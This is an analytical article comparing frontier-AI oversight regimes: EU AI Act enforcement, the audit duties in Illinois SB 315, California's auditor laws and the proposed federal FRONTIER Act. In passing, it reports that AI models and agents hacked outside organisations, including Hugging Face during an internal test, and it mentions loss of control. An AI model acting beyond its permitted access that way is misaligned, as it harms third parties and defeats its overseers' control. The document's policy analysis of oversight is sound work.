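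The article's term is "request", but a company that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the act's rules, giving misleading information, and denying access to a model, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access, which does not match Article 101. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion, thousands of times California's maximum for a violation. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently and must hear its side first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

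These powers could expose the misleading announcement in the biology example. Officials could ask for both sets of test results, have an independent biologist test the model with its filters off, and fine the company if it had hidden anything. But officials decide whether to investigate, and nothing in the act makes them examine every developer each year, as an Illinois auditor must.

### The first months of enforcement

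The AI Office spent the year before August 2026 in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It still prefers these dialogues and reserves its formal powers for cases where they fall short, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The dialogues have produced some access. OpenAI let the Commission use a new model before the law could compel it to, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission after their models hacked outside organisations in the summer, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July.

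The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the trade press was reporting on the requests by the 26th. In one set, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data. In the other, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security.

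The safety questions covered central parts of the code. The Commission asked how companies would stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, and how they monitored use after release. It also asked what access they gave external evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a consultancy's summary of reporting by Euractiv. The question about recommendations is useful because the summary of the external-evaluation rule mentions no obligation for companies to act on what evaluators tell them.

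It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives only a combined figure of more than 30 for safety and transparency. The Commission did not name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that some developers got no request because officials had already been talking to them closely, so the lack of a request would not show whether the Commission had concerns about a company.

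On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considered it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with particular incidents. Arab48 reported that officials were still reviewing the replies a month later. The reports on these requests mention no formal evaluation, restriction or fine.

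The AI Office has also opened an anonymous channel for people with inside knowledge of AI developers. It accepts reports from contractors as well as employees, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). California's special protection excludes contractors, so an outside tester who finds that a company has misreported a result may find it easier to report this to the AI Office than to California authorities. However, the channel alone does not protect the tester from losing future contracts.

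### Too many rules, or too few people to enforce them

Meta objected that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Newswav, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, called many of a draft's commitments for the riskiest models overly prescriptive and warned that they would lock in safety practices that were changing fast. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which had accepted the code, argued for industry-led standards developed alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*).

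Virkkunen replied, in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, that AI companies and others had helped design the code and that it suited their needs. The code's text provides a better answer, since it lets companies set their own risk tiers and states that a different method may achieve equal or better safety. This addresses most of the worry about locking in old practices, but not the complaint about cost, because a company that uses a different method has to document it and defend it to officials.

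Those who worry more about safety doubt that the AI Office has enough staff to use its powers. The code's drafters wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 working on the act as a whole. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which enforces no law but had recruited leading experts from AI companies by hiring quickly and paying well above normal government salaries. In May 2026 Christoph still called the unit small and feared that dialogue with companies would produce only vague assurances.

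The Commission has since appointed 60 independent experts to its scientific panel (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)) and a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Virkkunen has said that the EU has the tools it needs. The panel will help officials decide whether a particular model is dangerous, but it will help less with the routine work of reading every model report closely enough to notice a missing test. Because the reports and the dialogues are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much of that work gets done.

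## Illinois and California in 2026: annual audits and the approval of auditors

The EU's code has outsiders test models but not audit the companies that build them. Illinois will require company audits from 2028 under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Two months after the signing, California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on who may work as an AI auditor. California will approve and register auditors but does not require any frontier developer to hire one, and Illinois has no procedure for approving the auditors its law requires.

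### What an Illinois auditor examines

The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Before signing it, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

Most of the act follows California's SB 53, including the thresholds that define a large frontier developer. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance only with section 10 of the act, which contains the duties Illinois copied from California on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and truthful statements.

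The audit does not cover incident reports, which come under a different section. An auditor who found an incident the company had failed to report would not necessarily have to mention it. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor could raise the failure if it also violated the framework.

The duties to have a framework and to have it audited start on the same day. An auditor who began work in January 2028 would therefore have almost no record of compliance to check, unless the company had already been following a framework for California. The act requires a company to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

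In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. Readers could use these details to distinguish a thorough audit from one that only reviewed material on the company's website.

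The auditor has a broad right of access to "materials", but the Illinois General Assembly did not mention staff interviews or use of the model itself. An auditor could argue that the model is a material reasonably necessary for the audit, and most companies would probably let staff answer questions. But if an engineer refused to explain why a test result had changed between two drafts, the auditor could not cite a clause requiring an answer.

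### Whether the framework is any good

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its safety framework promised, while an adequacy audit checks whether keeping those promises would make the model acceptably safe.

Suppose a company's framework requires one biological weapons test before each release. Staff ask the finished product 20 dangerous questions with its filters on, and the company may release the model if it refuses to answer at least 15. The model refuses 19. The company files the results, a manager signs the form, and the transparency report gives the score accurately.

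A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong. Nobody tested the model with its filters off, so nobody learned that its answers would worry a biologist, but the framework didn't require that test. An adequacy auditor could fail the company on the same evidence. That auditor would ask why 15 refusals are enough when an attacker may need only one answer, how long the filters would hold against someone skilled at defeating them, and what a thief could do with stolen weights.

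Illinois requires an "independent audit of compliance", and the auditor's recommendations concern the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". As in California, the framework need only describe the company's approach, so a poor approach appears to satisfy the act if the company describes it clearly. The auditor must follow "best practices" when conducting the audit, but this does not require the company to match the best practices of its industry.

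The assessment of internal controls goes a little further, because it has to cover how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for carrying out its framework. If a head of safety had no power to delay a launch, the auditor could criticise that even if no launch had yet gone wrong. The auditor would be judging the quality of the company's management, not the quality of the biology test.

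The audit clause that California dropped from SB 53 in 2025 would have required auditors to check whether a company's protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. Illinois has no such requirement. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would go much further than either. Under the draft, a company would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year to assess the adequacy of its framework, governance and safeguards as well as its compliance, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing.

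There is a reasonable case for starting with compliance. Auditors should agree on whether a test took place, but they may well disagree on whether it was hard enough, and no accepted standard would settle the matter. Frameworks are also public, so biologists, journalists and rival companies can read the one in the example and object to a pass mark of 15, provided they can trust that the company follows its framework. An audit gives them grounds for that trust. The argument is weaker where the company has redacted the details or written "appropriate testing" instead of a number, because outsiders then have nothing definite to object to.

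Anthropic's June proposal for federal law is closer to an adequacy audit. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, covering how rigorous the report's analysis was, whether its redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with its main conclusions. In the example, the evaluator could write that the company's test was too easy to support its claim. An Illinois auditor could perhaps add such a remark, but the act does not require one.

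### Who may audit, and who reads the report

In Illinois, the developer chooses its own auditor, as long as the auditor has the required expertise. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

The act does not define "financial interest". It clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear about a firm that also sells the developer cybersecurity advice and hopes to keep that contract. The act does not limit how many years a firm may audit the same company or prevent the auditor's staff from taking jobs there afterwards. Other industries' long experience with these conflicts bears on how much protection the Illinois rules will give.

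Auditors don't need official approval, and no official can disqualify them. The civil penalties apply to developers, so an auditor who signed a careless report would face no fine under this act, though a client or investor might still sue under other laws.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a copy "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions, under much the same rules as in California. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

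State officials do not automatically see more of the report than the public does. They may ask the company for access, but even then the act provides for access "with redactions". The act exempts unredacted copies from the state's public records law, so legislators evidently expected officials to hold complete reports sometimes. But it provides no routine way to get them, and the Attorney General would probably have to demand the full report in an investigation or a lawsuit.

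This gives the audited company a lot of control over the disclosure of bad findings. If the auditor discovered that the company had hidden the bare model's answers, the company could argue that publishing the passage would help people build weapons, and it might be right about the details. But officials would need to know that the withheld passage also described a broken promise before they could decide whether to sue. The act also does not require the auditor to warn the state directly about an urgent danger, and it lets the company impose confidentiality requirements.

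A large developer that fails to have an audit, publish a required document or follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. A company might save money by skipping its first audit if the audit cost more than $1 million, but the lawsuit would be public and the next fine could be three times as large.

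An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but the company must publish the report, and one finding that it ignored its framework comes close to being evidence for the Attorney General's case. This gives companies a new reason to follow their frameworks and, as under SB 53, a reason to promise little in them.

In addition to the audit, Illinois requires a yearly disclosure statement so that it knows who it is regulating. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing one. The statement gives the company's addresses, contacts and main owners, which for a privately held company means anyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Developers will share the cost of administering the act.

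A developer can also comply with the Illinois act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A federal law that required only reports would not qualify, though Congress could still preempt the Illinois act.

### California's independent verification organizations

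Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. In the general IVO model, government sets the outcomes it wants, such as safety and security, and approved private experts check whether a system achieves them.

In California, outside groups "sponsor" bills that legislators then introduce. An organisation called Fathom sponsored SB 813, and Senator Jerry McNerney wrote it. McNerney's office says the law carries out a recommendation of the governor's expert group, which favoured outside evaluation in 2025. The IVO idea has spread beyond California. TechNet, a trade group, pointed to an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. The Great American AI Act would license IVOs nationally, as would the FRONTIER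 Act in the House.

The version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee considered in July was much more ambitious than the law. It would have created a seven-member commission, drawn from business, universities, civil society, labour, accountancy and the Attorney General's office, to write two sets of standards. The "minimum compliance standard" would have tested whether a system met state law. The "advanced safety standard" would have tested whether it went substantially beyond state law, including whether safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate to the system's purpose. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced standard, so they would have carried out adequacy audits using criteria set by a public body.

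Legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards before the final vote. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the law, gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO, write the application requirements, and set out procedures for suspending or removing one. It must consider existing standards, but it no longer has to write any for the AI systems. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods.

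The state will therefore assess the IVOs and leave them to decide what counts as a dangerous model. An IVO could still tell the company in the example that its biology test was too easy, because IVOs are recognised for their expertise in assessing risk and explaining the basis for their assessments. But two IVOs could use different tests and reach different conclusions about the same model, and a company could hire the one with the easier test.

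The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise on staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free of operational or management dependence on the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each year it must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. A legislator could use these reports to spot an IVO that had started to depend heavily on one client. The law does not require the IVO to submit its findings about particular models.

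SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or run an AI system in California. The CBS News headline about laws "requiring independent audits" is therefore wrong about frontier developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the companies should not "grade [their] own homework", but neither law stops them from doing so.

One reason to hire an auditor anyway is the possibility of a lawsuit. Under a clause that the committee added in July, if someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the clause does not shield a developer from liability. A company could tell the jury that it had hired an auditor, and the injured person could reply that the auditor had missed the danger or that the company had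 ignored the advice. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit can help a company reduce its liability under the law. That may often be true, but a damning report could help the other side.

A full shield would have been a stronger incentive but a worse one, because an auditor's approval would have been so valuable to companies expecting lawsuits that they would have looked for auditors who gave it easily. People harmed by a model would also have lost their case when an auditor they had no part in choosing made a mistake.

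### What the registry asks of auditors

AB 1405 applies to a wider group than the IVOs. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

A company that voluntarily hired someone to check its compliance with SB 53 would need a registered auditor. It is less certain whether an Illinois audit would also require one. Auditors have to list the California laws under which they work, which suggests that the registration requirement doesn't cover audits for other states. But the Illinois audit examines many of the same controls that SB 53 requires, so a firm auditing a San Francisco company for Illinois would be wise to register.

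To register, an auditor submits contact details, any certifications, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about its accuracy. There is no exam or minimum number of years in the profession. The agency publishes the submitted information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Each audit team must collectively have the knowledge to do the audit competently, but the act does not require the agency to check this before issuing a registration number.

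The rules on conflicts of interest are more demanding than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count by itself.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control system that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the subject of the audit.
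- Individual auditors may not look for or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law lets them apply for a job there as soon as they finish, which gives an auditor who hopes to do so a reason to be lenient.

The audit report must cover the audit's scope and results, ways to fix each deficiency, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must also disclose any material gaps in the evidence or in the access it received. The Illinois act gives auditors a right of access, but neither California law does. A company in California could therefore refuse to show the bare model's test results, but the auditor would have to record the refusal if it left a material gap. The report goes to the company, which does not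 have to publish it or send it to the state, so the public might never learn of the gap.

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, and a violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The act protects an auditor's employees from retaliation if they report their employer, but it doesn't set fines.

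The law treats licensed accountants differently from other auditors. If they follow their profession's rules, they are considered to meet the law's independence requirements. They are also considered to meet its requirements for the contents of reports, provided they cover the required subjects. The state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accountants have far more experience than AI researchers of staying independent from a client, but independence rules, such as the ban on owning a client's shares, don't help anyone judge technical questions, such as whether a biology test was too easy.

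### Supporters, opponents and the companies' influence

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. OpenAI also endorsed both California bills in a blog post and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The companies' support is some evidence that they consider the rules workable, but it is weak evidence of how strict the rules are. The Illinois audit checks each company against a framework that the company writes itself, and California's scheme for IVOs is voluntary. Anthropic's position has also changed considerably. In 2024 it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought the right standards were not yet obvious. By June 2026 Amodei was comparing frontier models to aircraft and arguing that government should block the release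 of those that fail high safety standards, which Illinois does not do.

In supporting SB 813, the Alliance for Secure AI wrote that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that technical rules written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that also backed the bill, liked the flexibility of letting the state set goals while experts verified the results. Both letters addressed the earlier bill, in which a commission would have set standards. The argument about qualifications applies equally to the final law, but the argument about goals doesn't, because the state no longer has to set any for AI systems.

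The California Chamber of Commerce opposed that version unless legislators amended it. It argued that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and that standards bodies normally bring together thousands of experts over many years. TechNet objected that developers would face conflicting definitions of good practice in different states. After the commission was removed, the Business Software Alliance still opposed both bills because they would create a California-specific system while national and international standards were developing. The final text of SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing standards and accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

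Trade groups had also opposed the 2025 version of AB 1405. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* lists Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai as supporters. In a letter, the Chamber and three other groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have proper credentials and to face consequences for misconduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded from this letter that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules about who may audit, not a lack of interest. That is generous to the trade groups, since companies that dislike audits also have good reason to complain about a shortage of auditors. But the shortage is real and self-perpetuating. Legislatures hesitate to require audits because there are few auditors, and few people become auditors because nobody has to hire them.

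California is organising the auditing profession before requiring frontier AI companies to use it, while Illinois is requiring audits first and expects a profession to follow. The Illinois approach seems more likely to produce working auditors by 2028, though the first ones may be learning on the job. Auditors on California's registry will get some work from another law, SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. That experience will not easily transfer to auditing for biological weapons risks.

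AI companies could also shape the bodies meant to check them. SB 813 requires the working groups on standards and criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies. The companies could press for criteria that favour cheap, undemanding audits, and they will then choose and pay the auditors who meet those criteria. The July version of the bill raised a similar problem at a higher level because it would have given business two seats on the commission. The advocacy group Encode was more concerned that the governor would appoint most of the members, and the bill's author agreed to give two of the appointments to the legislature.

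Excluding engineers would be a mistake, because they know better than anyone how a company could make a weak test look impressive. Rival companies have some reason to object when one of them proposes a rule that suits only itself, but they agree on keeping audits cheap. The law also requires the working groups to include AI safety experts. The agency makes the final decision and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. Whether the companies dominate will depend on who else attends and on whether the agency has staff who can tell when an engineer's objection is sound.

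### What the states still have to write

The most important document Illinois still lacks is a set of audit criteria. The act requires the emergency management agency to set up systems for incident reports and disclosure statements, but it does not require anyone to define "substantially complied" or decide how many test records an auditor must check. General auditing standards were not written for frontier models. Unless the state or a professional body issues guidance, each auditor and its client will settle these questions in their contract, and two audits with the same conclusion may rest on very different amounts of work.

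California has to write nearly all the rules for IVOs, including what expertise is sufficient and which conflicts of interest disqualify an applicant. For the registry, the agency must set fees and build the system for misconduct reports, and it may add professional standards. It will also need to specify which standards count as "identified" under SB 813, because the clause on lawsuits depends on that word.

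| Date in the statutes | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The act takes effect and large developers must file disclosure statements | SB 813 takes effect |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers must have a framework and begin yearly audits | The agency's criteria and procedures for IVOs are due |
| 1 January 2029 | The state's first yearly report on incidents is due | The registry must be open, and unregistered auditors may no longer do covered audits |

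On these dates, Illinois companies would have to start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria for IVOs were due, and a year before California's registry had to open. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that makes some of California's deadlines about a year earlier and asks a group of experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. According to Mondaq, the order also raises the possibility of stationing IVOs inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that government could verify. SB 813 gives IVOs no right to enter a company's offices, so the state would need the companies' consent or another law to station them there.

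## The FRONTIER Act: federally licensed auditors

Illinois requires audits and California approves auditors, but neither state does both. A bill in the House of Representatives would do both nationally. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, as well as whether the company had followed its own rules.

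### From a 269-page draft to a separate bill

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the draft.

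The draft applied its audit duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, and would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The FRONTIER Act instead gives oversight to a new official and provides no money for it beyond a registration fee.

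As a single bill, the draft might have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. In July, the Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and a floor vote in December. Like every other unfinished bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January if it has not been enacted.

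### Three tiers of developer

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their spending as well as their revenue over the previous 36 months. Both figures include the developer's corporate affiliates.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
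| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also a published safety framework, registration, reports on internal use and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

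A start-up could enter the middle tier long before it reached California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. But it has to meet both of the tier's tests, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on training and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its models were.

The new official can raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill tells the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. This is odd, because those advances let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold.

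### Reports, frameworks and the compliance audit

A developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the results of each catastrophic risk assessment the developer carried out under its framework. Developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework, so they may have no results to report.

Companies may redact what they publish, for much the same reasons as in California, but they must send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. In the biology example, a developer that blacked out the score of the model without its filters would still have to show that score to a federal official. The bill's rules on false statements are weaker than California's. They penalise false statements that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, false information in a large developer's registration, and material misrepresentations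 in a very large developer's reports on how it has responded to its IVO. They don't cover a misleading announcement on the company's blog.

The framework covers familiar subjects, such as risk thresholds, the security of model weights and decisions about internal use, but the Commerce Department must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. For example, it could require every large developer to test its models with the filters off. A company could then no longer pass its audit just by meeting undemanding commitments.

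The compliance audit follows Illinois's almost word for word, but usefully gives auditors access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents, so an engineer could not simply refuse to explain a changed test result. These auditors don't need a licence. The drafting is unclear on whether the department gets their full reports, because one clause gives it a redacted copy while another seems to require an unredacted copy of anything the company publishes with redactions.

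Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Theft of a model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does any loss of control. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and OpenAI would probably have had to report it under this definition. After that attack, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam (D-Virginia), wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

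An alarming test result still does not count as an incident, but large developers must send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months by default.

The maximum fine for breaking these rules is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a new violation. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in can sue. If the US Attorney General sues first, states can't bring their own case over the same violation while the federal case is pending. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it and settle for very little.

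### How an organisation gets a licence

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. It does not mention a Senate vote on the appointment. Licensing would then work as follows:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, and after inviting public comment, the Under Secretary issues rules on licences, conflicts of interest and the minimum content of assessments. IVOs will have to report where their money comes from and check the independence of their own staff and leaders.
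2. An applicant submits a plan. It sets out the benchmarks and methods the applicant will use, how it will keep them up to date, how it will recommend and follow up corrections, which subcontractors it will hire, and what qualifies its staff for the work.
3. The Under Secretary grants a licence only on finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular dangers may advise.
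4. Once the Under Secretary has licensed an IVO with room for a client, very large developers have a year to hire one. A company that reaches the top tier later has at least 90 days.

Even if the Under Secretary met the deadline and issued a licence the same day, the first companies would not need an IVO until about a year and a half after enactment. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. The fourth step could also make the duty begin too early, because licensing a single small IVO with room for one client starts the countdown for every very large developer.

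The plan must be adequate "to ensure" that the models an IVO assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. No auditor can ensure that, since the developer decides whether to take its advice. A strict Under Secretary could use the phrase to refuse every applicant, though a court would probably expect a more practical reading.

As in California, each IVO proposes its own methods, but under the FRONTIER Act a federal official has to approve them. An earlier bill, Senator John Hickenlooper's Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) AI Act, first introduced in 2024, sought common standards without a mandate. It would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors, and developers would not have had to hire one. Such guidelines would still help the Under Secretary, who would otherwise have to work out within 180 days what a competent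 assessment looks like.

### Who hires the IVO, and what it can see

The developer chooses its IVO from the licensed ones. The bill uses the word "retain" and does not specify who pays, but presumably the developer does. For the compliance audit, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result and bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It has no such clause for IVOs and leaves the matter to the Under Secretary's rules.

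Those rules will have to set out how an IVO can be independent of the AI industry when a handful of AI companies provide most of its income. The bill doesn't stop a company from replacing an IVO that criticises it, or limit how long the two may work together. It does require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

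Once hired, an IVO has the right to request unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and it must cover models that the company uses only internally. The company may impose security rules, but they must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the company withholds something important, the IVO must record that in its report, and the company risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. An IVO may subcontract part of the work, for example by hiring a biology laboratory for one set of tests, but it remains responsible for the result.

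The IVO must report at least every six months and may choose to report more often. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't hold back a final report or negotiate over it before officials see it. The lead assessor signs a statement that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material. If the IVO learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, perhaps because a model has gained a new ability, it has seven days to say so.

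The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including one to check whether an earlier finding was right. This power could do more to keep IVOs honest than most of the independence rules, provided the Under Secretary sometimes assigns a different IVO.

### How much risk is acceptable

The bill sets the standard an IVO uses to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Risk is acceptable if the safeguards ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

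This standard can permit a lot of risk. Suppose an IVO estimated that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a biological attack that would kill a million people. On average, that is 1,000 deaths. If the developer could persuade the IVO that the model would help find a drug that saved 2,000 lives, the model would pass. In practice, nobody can calculate either figure with much confidence, and the developer will know more than the IVO about the benefits and have an incentive to estimate them optimistically.

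The comparison of benefits with risk also leaves out whether the company could have reduced the risk at low cost. If a model's benefits were large enough to exceed its risk, the company could skip an inexpensive safeguard and still meet the standard. The duty of care in the 2026 Senate draft would have handled that case better because it would have required reasonable precautions.

Still, any law that allows frontier models inevitably allows some risk, and keeping a useful model off the market may also lead to deaths. The standard also lets an IVO fail a company that state auditors would have to pass. In the earlier example, a company could release its model if the model refused 15 of 20 dangerous questions. An IVO could reject that pass mark even if the company had applied it faithfully.

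### After an unfavourable report

The IVO's report must identify each serious weakness and recommend corrections. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the report. If officials think the company has redacted too much, the Under Secretary can review the full text and decide.

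The bill doesn't clearly require the company to fix the problem. Its penalties apply to a company that fails to respond or misrepresents its response, but not to one that openly declines the advice. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether developers or IVOs would have to take that action. Unless the rules require developers to act, a company could publish a report that its safeguards are inadequate and keep selling the model. It might not be breaking this law, though it would be taking a large risk with customers, investors and juries.

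### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can also act without a referral.

The Secretary needs only a preliminary judgement to issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decides that the danger is too urgent to wait. The company then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and rule. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

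The Secretary must make a written finding to go beyond the provisional order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on that model's outputs.

Violating an order can cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who does so wilfully risks up to ten years in prison.

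The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then appeal. The court may overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful, a test that gives officials considerable leeway. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one follows, except to hear claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional.

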